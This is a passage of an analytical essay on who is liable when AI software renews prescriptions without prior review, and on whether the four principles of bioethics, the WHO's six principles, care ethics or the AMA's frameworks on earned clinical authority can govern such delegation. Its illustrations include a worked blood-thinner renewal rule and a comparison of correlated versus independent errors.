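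| Product liability | The company | The software was defective and the defect caused the death | One wrong answer may not prove a defect, and courts have not agreed on whether software is a product |

The closest precedent concerns software that doctors used, not software that acted alone. After Josh Sampson died of a congenital heart condition, Alicia Sampson sued a clinic, its doctors and HeartWise, which had licensed its heart-screening program to the clinic. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that HeartWise owed no duty of care over the interpretation of scans or the diagnosis, because its licence left final responsibility for those to the clinic. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* records that the court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, along with the negligence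 claims against the clinic and two doctors. Bettelheim's report that the developer was not held liable is therefore true only of negligence.

HeartWise could say that a clinician made the final judgement. A company whose software renews prescriptions with no prior review could not truthfully say this, so its defence should be much weaker. It might try to keep the defence by adding a licence clause that gives the named prescriber final responsibility for renewals she never sees. That clause would create a moral crumple zone, and a court would have good reason to look at who actually decided.

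Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hilbert was speaking of AI in general and Mello of AI that renews prescriptions, so their claims don't conflict. His account suggests how courts may rule when someone brings them a case about prescription renewal by AI.

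Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. This should help a patient who wins a case, since a young company might otherwise be unable to pay. But liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so a policy cannot settle the question Mello says is open.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Cognizant notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive. Liability standards specifically for AI errors remain rare. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey, published in November 2025, in which only four countries in the European region reported having them.

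### What doctors want the law to be

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, instead of the physician, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

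Bettelheim describes further demands that physicians be protected from liability if an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product would be held responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The proposal about required use is the easiest to defend because it gives responsibility to whoever took the choice away from the doctor. Insurance and disclosure would help patients directly. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice is reasonable if it means only that disagreeing with software is not in itself negligent. Without that protection, doctors might follow bad advice for fear of having to explain in court why they ignored it.

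Protection broader than that could leave patients without a remedy. In a variant of Irene's case, the software correctly warns that her swollen lip may be a reaction to lisinopril, and her doctor dismisses the warning without reading it. The software is not defective, so the vendor owes nothing. A law that shielded every refusal to follow AI advice would excuse the doctor too. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have dismissed the warning, and there seems to be no good reason to abandon that test.

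The AMA has an interest in this dispute because its members would pay less if vendors paid more. It also owns the billing codes that American medicine uses, and National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes its proposal for codes that would let hospitals charge for some AI analyses done without a physician. Hospitals and device makers have interests too. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. These interests don't make any group's arguments wrong, but patients have no comparable lobby.

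In a 2024 report quoted by JD Supra, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, stated that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harms. Law360 reported that this applied even when a hospital or other employer supplied the AI. The federation acknowledged that how far a board should hold a doctor accountable depends on the context.

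The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a board decides whether a doctor is fit to practise and a court decides who pays. A state could make the vendor compensate Irene's family and still let the board ask why the prescription carried the name of a doctor who had not read it. On 12 November 2026, three days after the AMA adopted its policy, the two organisations released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities. Neither organisation can change liability law, which legislatures and courts make. However, state boards can already decide whether to discipline doctors who sign for software they do not supervise, except where the state, as in Utah, has promised that those doctors will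 not be disciplined.

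## Proposals to keep, supplement or replace the four principles

Courts and legislatures can decide who pays for a harmful AI decision without touching the principles of bioethics. The case for changing the principles themselves goes like this:

1. The four principles assume a human being who decides about one patient at a time.
2. When an AI system acts without prior approval, no human decides about the individual patient, and one system decides about thousands of them.
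3. Specifying the principles more precisely cannot repair this mismatch.
4. So bioethics needs additional principles or a different starting point.

### Does delegation break the principles?

The first premise is true of many everyday rules. Informed consent, for example, assumes a clinician who can notice that a patient is confused. The premise is less clearly true of the principles behind the rules. Non-maleficence forbids harming patients, and a hospital can breach it as easily as a surgeon can. The principle of respect for autonomy can also govern conduct without requiring an attitude, though someone might object that only a person can respect another person's autonomy. A hospital that treats a woman against her refusal has failed to respect her autonomy, whatever its staff feel about her.

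The principles began with decisions about groups of people. The Belmont commissioners wrote for research, in which an investigator plans what will happen to hundreds of people and a review board approves the plan before anyone enrols. Justice also concerns how benefits and burdens fall across many people. The focus on one doctor and one patient comes from the clinical cases bioethicists use to teach the method, such as the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion.

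The second premise is right about the individual case. When software renewed Irene's lisinopril, nobody considered her swollen lip. But the clinic's managers had decided that nobody would read requests before the software acted on them. Delegation moves the human decision from the case to the policy, so people decide for every patient at once, before they know the facts of each case. Research boards have long applied the principles to such decisions. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise, and the test of that premise is what kind of rules specification can produce.

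### What 227 articles show

In *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic case for keeping the four principles. They searched two medical databases up to February 2024, screened 10,107 abstracts, and kept 227 articles that discussed ethical issues for patients. They sorted each concern under one of the four principles and divided the principles into 29 more specific issues.

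Every concern fitted under the four principles, which came up in similar numbers of articles: 148 raised issues of non-maleficence, 136 of beneficence, 136 of justice and 130 of respect for autonomy. The most common specific issues were privacy (107 articles), transparency (93) and bias (80). Gorelik and colleagues also compared their themes with the general lists of principles that governments and technology companies have issued for AI. Two themes, the relationship between clinician and patient and the humane side of care, were missing from those lists. A hospital that replaced the four principles with one of the lists could therefore overlook both.

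The complete fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the team started with the four principles as categories and looked for issues to put under them. Two headings, "benefits" and "harms", would probably also have covered nearly everything. Some issues could also have gone under a different principle. The team put accountability under justice, for example, but a clinic might want it mainly to prevent harm.

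The review also has little bearing on delegation. It included only articles that mentioned AI in the context of human input or oversight, and the team thought of AI as a partner to clinicians rather than an independent agent. Only 25 of the articles discussed the need for human oversight, and five discussed technology addiction or overreliance on algorithms. Because 42% of the articles were editorials, the counts reflect what people were writing about by early 2024 rather than which problems were serious.

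K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert also criticized principlism in 1990, arguing that a list of principles can include every concern without settling what anyone should do. They called the principles "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration", in a passage that Heuser and colleagues quote. For example, a clinic can accept from the principle of non-maleficence that harm matters and still not know whether software should renew a blood thinner when the patient's kidney test is overdue. Clouser and Gert thought that only a unified moral theory could give clear answers when principles conflict.

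Gorelik and colleagues reply that the principles were always a starting point rather than a complete theory, and that bioethics has tools for resolving conflicts. They suggest the rule of double effect, which permits an act with both good and bad effects if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is in proportion to the bad. The rule does not help much with the blood thinner. Renewing a drug is not wrong in itself, the clinic does not intend any bleeding, and bleeding is not how the drug prevents strokes. Only proportion is left to judge, so the clinic still has to weigh preventing strokes against the risk of bleeding, which is the problem it started with.

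### From "do no harm" to a prescribing rule

Principlists have a better reply, which is to produce the rule. Suppose a committee has to specify non-maleficence for software that renews apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes. The kidneys help clear the drug from the body, so a patient whose kidneys are failing may bleed. The committee's first attempt is:

*The software may not renew apixaban unless the patient has had a kidney test in the past twelve months.*

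The committee tries this on a patient whose test is two months overdue, whose tablets run out tomorrow, and who cannot see a doctor for three weeks. The rule would leave her without the drug and might cause the stroke it was meant to prevent. A rule derived from non-maleficence should not do that, so the committee revises it:

*If the test is overdue, the software may renew once, for up to 30 days, and must arrange a test. It may not renew again without the result.*

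Another patient has an overdue test and mentions that his stools have turned black, a possible sign of internal bleeding. Renewing the drug could be dangerous, but so could stopping it, and he needs a person to examine him. The committee adds that any sign of bleeding must go to a clinician the same day.

A third patient refuses the blood test but still wants her tablets. Respect for autonomy lets her refuse the test, but it does not entitle her to a prescription from software that cannot check whether the dose is safe without it. The committee sends her to a doctor, who can discuss the risk with her and may prescribe the tablets anyway. Heuser and colleagues report Søren Holm's warning that specification and balancing could give autonomy too much weight. The committee would make that mistake if it let the software accept her refusal and renew the prescription indefinitely.

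The resulting rule is usable, and much of it resembles what Utah's policy office proposed for blood thinners. So specification can handle a system that acts without prior approval, at least for one drug. Clouser and Gert could still object that the principle contributed very little to the rule. The periods of twelve months and 30 days came from medical knowledge and judgement, and another committee could defend 14 days or 60. The philosopher John Arras and other casuists, who reason from particular cases, could add that the committee changed its rule each time because of a patient rather than anything in the principle.

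Principlists can accept most of this, because they have always adjusted rules and judgements about cases until the two fit together. The committee rejected the first rule on the basis of the principle, since a safety rule that causes strokes defeats its own purpose. The next committee, perhaps working on a diabetes drug, can use the principle to ask the same question about who gets hurt if the software refuses. Clouser and Gert are right that the principle does not determine the number of days, but a unified moral theory would not determine it either.

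### One fault, ten thousand patients

The committee considered one patient at a time, so it could have missed a kind of harm that appears only when one system treats many people. A single model can repeat the same mistake with every patient who presents the same facts, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another.

Suppose 10,000 people take two drugs that interact dangerously. In all three arrangements below, each patient faces a 1% chance that whoever renews the prescription will overlook the interaction.

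| Source of the errors | Average number of patients harmed | Chance that nobody is harmed | Chance that more than 1,000 are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slips, each independent of the others | 100 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 100 doctors with 100 patients each; each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing about the interaction | 100 | 37% | Less than one in ten million |
| One model with a 1% chance of a fault that affects every patient | 100 | 99% | 1% |

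If errors are independent, the number of patients harmed will nearly always be between 70 and 130, but with one model it will be either zero or 10,000. The middle row is closer to ordinary medicine, because a doctor who doesn't know about an interaction will miss it repeatedly, but only in her own patients.

The difference between these arrangements matters to patients, but an ethics that considers one patient at a time doesn't account for it, since each patient's risk of a wrong renewal is 1% in all of them. If the region's hospitals can treat 500 such emergencies at once, they can cope with about 100 scattered cases, but a faulty model would cause 10,000 at once and leave 9,500 people without treatment. A fault could also harm only one group, such as people with a rare kidney disease.

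This is the best reason for adding something to the four principles. But shared errors can be easier to stop. If the operator noticed the pattern after 200 patients and switched the software off, the average number harmed would fall from 100 to two (1% of 200). Nobody could stop a hundred unrelated errors with one such action. One closely watched model could therefore be much safer than a hundred doctors if the harm appears quickly. If the drugs damaged patients' kidneys over several years, the fault could reach all 10,000 before anybody noticed.

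### The WHO's six principles and proportionality

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the best-known longer list in 2021, in its guidance *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. It has six principles:

- Protect human autonomy.
- Promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest.
- Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility.
- Foster responsibility and accountability.
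- Ensure inclusiveness and equity.
- Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

Three of these largely restate the original four principles, combining beneficence and non-maleficence into one. Transparency and accountability together amount to explicability. Under the last item, which adds the most, developers and users should keep assessing a system while it is in use, limit its environmental impact and prepare health workers for the changes it brings. Continued assessment would catch the fault in the example above before it affected everyone.

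The WHO's autonomy principle covers patients' consent and privacy, but it also requires humans to remain in control of medical decisions. These demands can conflict. A patient who prefers her automated insulin pump to calculating doses herself exercises her autonomy by giving up control of each dose. If the principle requires a human to control every decision, it forbids her pump and all implanted defibrillators. If it requires only that humans control the system as a whole, it leaves open how much they may delegate.

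Other additions come from public health ethics, which deals with measures that affect whole populations, such as quarantine and vaccination. In 2014, Peter Schröder-Bäck and colleagues proposed seven principles for teaching the subject, adding health maximisation, efficiency and proportionality to the familiar four. Proportionality usually means that a measure's benefit to the public must justify the burdens it places on individuals. For AI, it could mean that the number of patients exposed to a new system should be in proportion to the evidence that the system is safe.

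That would give the committee a rule it had not thought of. An operator would have to try each new version on, say, 200 patients before giving it to 10,000. If the fault affected all of them and the operator noticed it, at most 200 people would be harmed. The rule would work less well against rare faults. If only one patient in a thousand takes the dangerous combination, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 200 takes it.

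A principlist can reply that the rule follows from the existing principles. Non-maleficence forbids exposing patients to risks that a careful operator could avoid, and a short trial avoids most of this risk. Beneficence, as Beauchamp defines it, already includes weighing benefits against risks and costs. This reply seems largely right, because proportionality looks more like an instruction for balancing existing duties than a distinct duty like non-maleficence.

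Even if hospitals could treat everyone, people would still disagree about whether a 1% chance of harming 10,000 people is worse than the near certainty of harming about 100. Those who think it is worse believe that a disaster is bad in a way that the risk to each patient does not capture. The four principles do not settle this, and neither would adding "proportionality" to the list, because people would still disagree about what was proportionate. The practical argument for a longer list is that it reminds committees to ask about populations, but a checklist could do the same.

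### Care and relationships

Care ethicists object more radically that weighing principles is the wrong place to begin. Their approach developed from the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), which argued that theories of moral development had undervalued attention to relationships and particular people's needs. The political theorist Joan Tronto later wrote that good care requires attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to how the other person receives it.

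An invented patient, Walter, has taken an antidepressant since his wife died. Every three months, software asks him whether it is working. He types "same as ever" and receives his tablets, but he has stopped cooking and rarely leaves the house. He agreed to use the software, the drug is appropriate, continuing it does him no harm, and everyone at the clinic gets the same service. A care ethicist would say that the clinic has still failed him, because nobody there is paying attention to him. A nurse who spoke to him every three months might have heard in his voice that something was wrong.

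Principlists reply that this is a failure of beneficence, because the clinic could have benefited Walter by finding out how he was living but did not. Care ethicists can answer that the principle helps identify the failure only after somebody has noticed Walter, and that noticing him was the hard part. They have a point, but Beauchamp had already conceded that principles need people with moral insight to use them. The example shows that a clinic should keep someone in contact with patients like Walter, but not that it should stop using principles.

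Care ethics also needs to be supplemented when carers cannot attend to everyone. A nurse who has time to call only 50 of a clinic's 2,000 patients each week cannot choose them by attentiveness alone. She could start with the people most likely to be in trouble or with those who have waited longest, and choosing between these groups is a question of justice. Software might help by identifying patients who have stopped collecting their tablets.

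Relational accounts of autonomy are less opposed to principlism. On these accounts, people form their values and make their choices through relationships, so an autonomous patient need not be someone who decides alone. A woman who renews her prescription on her phone at midnight is free from interference, but she may choose less well than she would after talking to her sister or her doctor. Relationships can also take away a patient's freedom to choose, as Macklin feared when Jehovah's Witnesses refused blood in front of relatives. Principlists can accommodate both points by specifying respect for autonomy to include the offer of a conversation, in private if the patient wishes. This would change their account of what autonomy requires but keep it as one of the four principles.

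### Starting from patients' lives

Heuser and colleagues want developers to start closer to how patients live. They use the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's notion of a form of life, a set of shared practices that shapes how people handle events such as birth, illness, ageing and death. These practices carry expectations about what people should do, most of them unwritten. Heuser and colleagues argue that a system of principles cannot capture all of this, and that people need judgement to see what matters in a particular form of life.

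For example, a daughter might fill her father's pill box every Sunday and notice whether he has missed any tablets and whether he is steady on his feet. A designer who thinks of prescription renewal as a transaction between a patient and a pharmacy might arrange for the tablets to arrive in sealed daily packets. The father would take the right drugs, but the daughter might stop coming on Sundays. The renewal software's accuracy figures would not show that her checks had been lost. The designer could have learned about those checks by watching how families manage medicines before building anything.

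This is good advice for developers, and principlists have no reason to reject it, since anyone who specifies a rule needs to know how it will affect the people who live under it. Practices can also be bad, though. Thomas Percival's custom of hiding the truth from gravely ill patients was once part of how people lived with illness, and in some families the husband answers every question the doctor asks his wife. Criticising such customs requires a standard from outside them. Heuser and colleagues offer their approach as a supplement to principles, so they can take that standard from the principles.

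### Do principles need a profession?

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors belong to a profession with shared aims, duties to patients and the power to discipline its members, and that AI developers mostly lack these. A company's engineers may care about patients, but the company also has to serve its investors. Principles that guide a doctor may therefore be only a public statement when a company adopts them.

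The principles can also change as they pass from medicine to technology. Heuser and colleagues cite a review by Jobin and colleagues in which AI guidelines mentioned freedom and autonomy much less often than transparency, fairness, non-maleficence and responsibility. A vendor could follow its industry's guidelines and still neglect autonomy, which medical ethics emphasizes.

Principlists can reply that Mittelstadt has found a problem with enforcement. If a company ignores non-maleficence, it has done wrong, and the remedy is to make it comply. A hospital that buys the company's software still has its own duties to patients, and it can use the contract to uphold them by requiring tests, notice of updates and access to error reports.

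The reply works less well for a company that offers prescriptions directly to the public, because no hospital stands between the company and the patient. Doctronic's patients depend on the company's good conduct, its physicians, the terms of its contract with Utah and the threat of lawsuits. Mittelstadt's proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk AI and putting more of the ethical burden on organisations than on individual engineers. These two proposals would change who owes duties to patients and what happens when someone breaches those duties, without requiring a new principle.

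### Changing the rules for roles

Medical organisations and legislatures have mostly taken this institutional route, leaving the principles alone and changing the rules about who may do what. In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five responsibilities that the AMA expects physicians to keep however good the technology becomes: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation.

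The framework allows some tasks that physicians now perform to move to other professionals, to patients or to technology, with physicians helping to decide what can move safely. Judgement and accountability stay with physicians. However, the framework does not explain how to tell a task from a judgement, and people disagree about which a given decision involves. For example, software may take over prescription renewals if they are a task, but Utah's medical board insisted that they are a judgement about a patient's circumstances, which would mean that software may only advise.

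It also rests partly on the prediction that patients will continue to need synthesis and discernment that technology alone cannot provide. A viewpoint published in *JAMA* the same week argued instead that AI alone is likely to be better at the cognitive parts of medicine than physicians with or without AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Its authors included researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the chief executive of an AI health company, and the investor Vinod Khosla. Some of them would profit if they were right, and the AMA's members would lose work. Accountability is a stronger reason for keeping physicians involved, because it does not depend on their being more accurate than software.

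The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions is instead centred on the principle, quoted by Kallur, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under it, a clinic first identifies what the AI does, for which patients and in what setting. The clinic then examines the evidence that the AI can do this and what would happen if it failed, decides what the AI may do and under whose oversight, and assigns accountability. It keeps reviewing the evidence and the permission, so the AI's authority can grow or shrink. The AMA already takes a similar approach to billing for new medical services. As National Law Review explains, it gives emerging technologies temporary codes, which expire if the evidence for them does not reach the required standard.

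Earned authority fits delegation better than a fixed list of physicians' tasks. It would have allowed IDx-DR to screen for eye disease after its trial, without anyone having to decide whether screening was "judgement". But the framework, at least in Kallur's summary, does not say how much evidence is enough or who should assess it. If the clinic assesses it, a clinic that saves money by using the software will be judging its own case. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) points out that the framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers, though the AMA says its questions will guide the association's work on liability, licensure and regulation. On 29 October the AMA followed it with another framework on how to divide responsibility for failures, as Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

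The October framework is also hard to reconcile with policies that delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted in June. The AMA says these policies describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and Pierce reports that they call for regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in health care. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". The framework and the policies may be compatible if a physician can lead a service without approving each decision, and if authority to perform one function is different from a licence to practise medicine. On a stricter reading of the June policies, no amount of evidence would justify giving an AI the authority to decide.

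*Beyond the Exam* openly takes the stricter view of some decisions. It and the October framework would probably agree about life support, since software could hardly earn authority where a patient's death makes its mistakes hard to detect. They disagree about decisions where software could be shown to perform well. KFF reports that at least five states enacted laws in 2026 restricting AI in mental health care. These laws generally require a licensed human to provide therapy, so a company with excellent trial results would still have to persuade legislatures to change them.

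### One system under each approach

Suppose a clinic wants software to renew a common blood-pressure tablet without prior approval. In a trial with 30,000 patients, the software caused no more serious harm than ordinary care. A doctor audits a tenth of the renewals each month. The vendor plans to replace the underlying model in January. The table gives a reasonable reading of what each approach implies for this case.

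| Approach | What it would permit | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| The four principles, with specification | Renewal under written rules about tests, symptoms and doses | Renewal when a patient reports a warning sign, such as a swollen lip |
| The WHO's six principles | Renewal with disclosure and monitoring, if controlling the service is enough | The whole arrangement, if humans must control each decision |
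| Proportionality | Trying the January model on a small group first | Moving every patient to it on the same day |
| Care ethics | Renewal, if staff stay in touch with patients | Dropping the yearly visit because software handles renewals |
| Mittelstadt's argument | Renewal, if the vendor has enforceable duties | Relying on the vendor's voluntary code of ethics |
| American Medical Association, June | Advice to a physician who decides | Renewal by software alone, on the stricter reading |
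| AMA, August | Renewal, if it counts as a task and a physician remains accountable | Leaving clinical judgement or accountability to the software |
| AMA framework of 13 October | Renewal of this drug for patients like those in the trial | Adding other drugs, or keeping the same authority for the January model, without new evidence |

A careful clinic could meet nearly all of these conditions at once. The exceptions are the strict readings of the WHO's principles and the AMA's June policy, which would stop the clinic from delegating renewal at all.

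The January model would be the hardest test of earned authority. A vendor that updates its software every few months cannot run a trial with 30,000 patients each time. It could instead run the new model on the trial's stored requests and have doctors read every case in which the decision changed. If 1% changed, they would read 300 cases, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. This would not reveal mistakes that both models make or changes in the questions the new model asks patients, so the clinic would still need to start with a small group of patients and monitor what happened to them.
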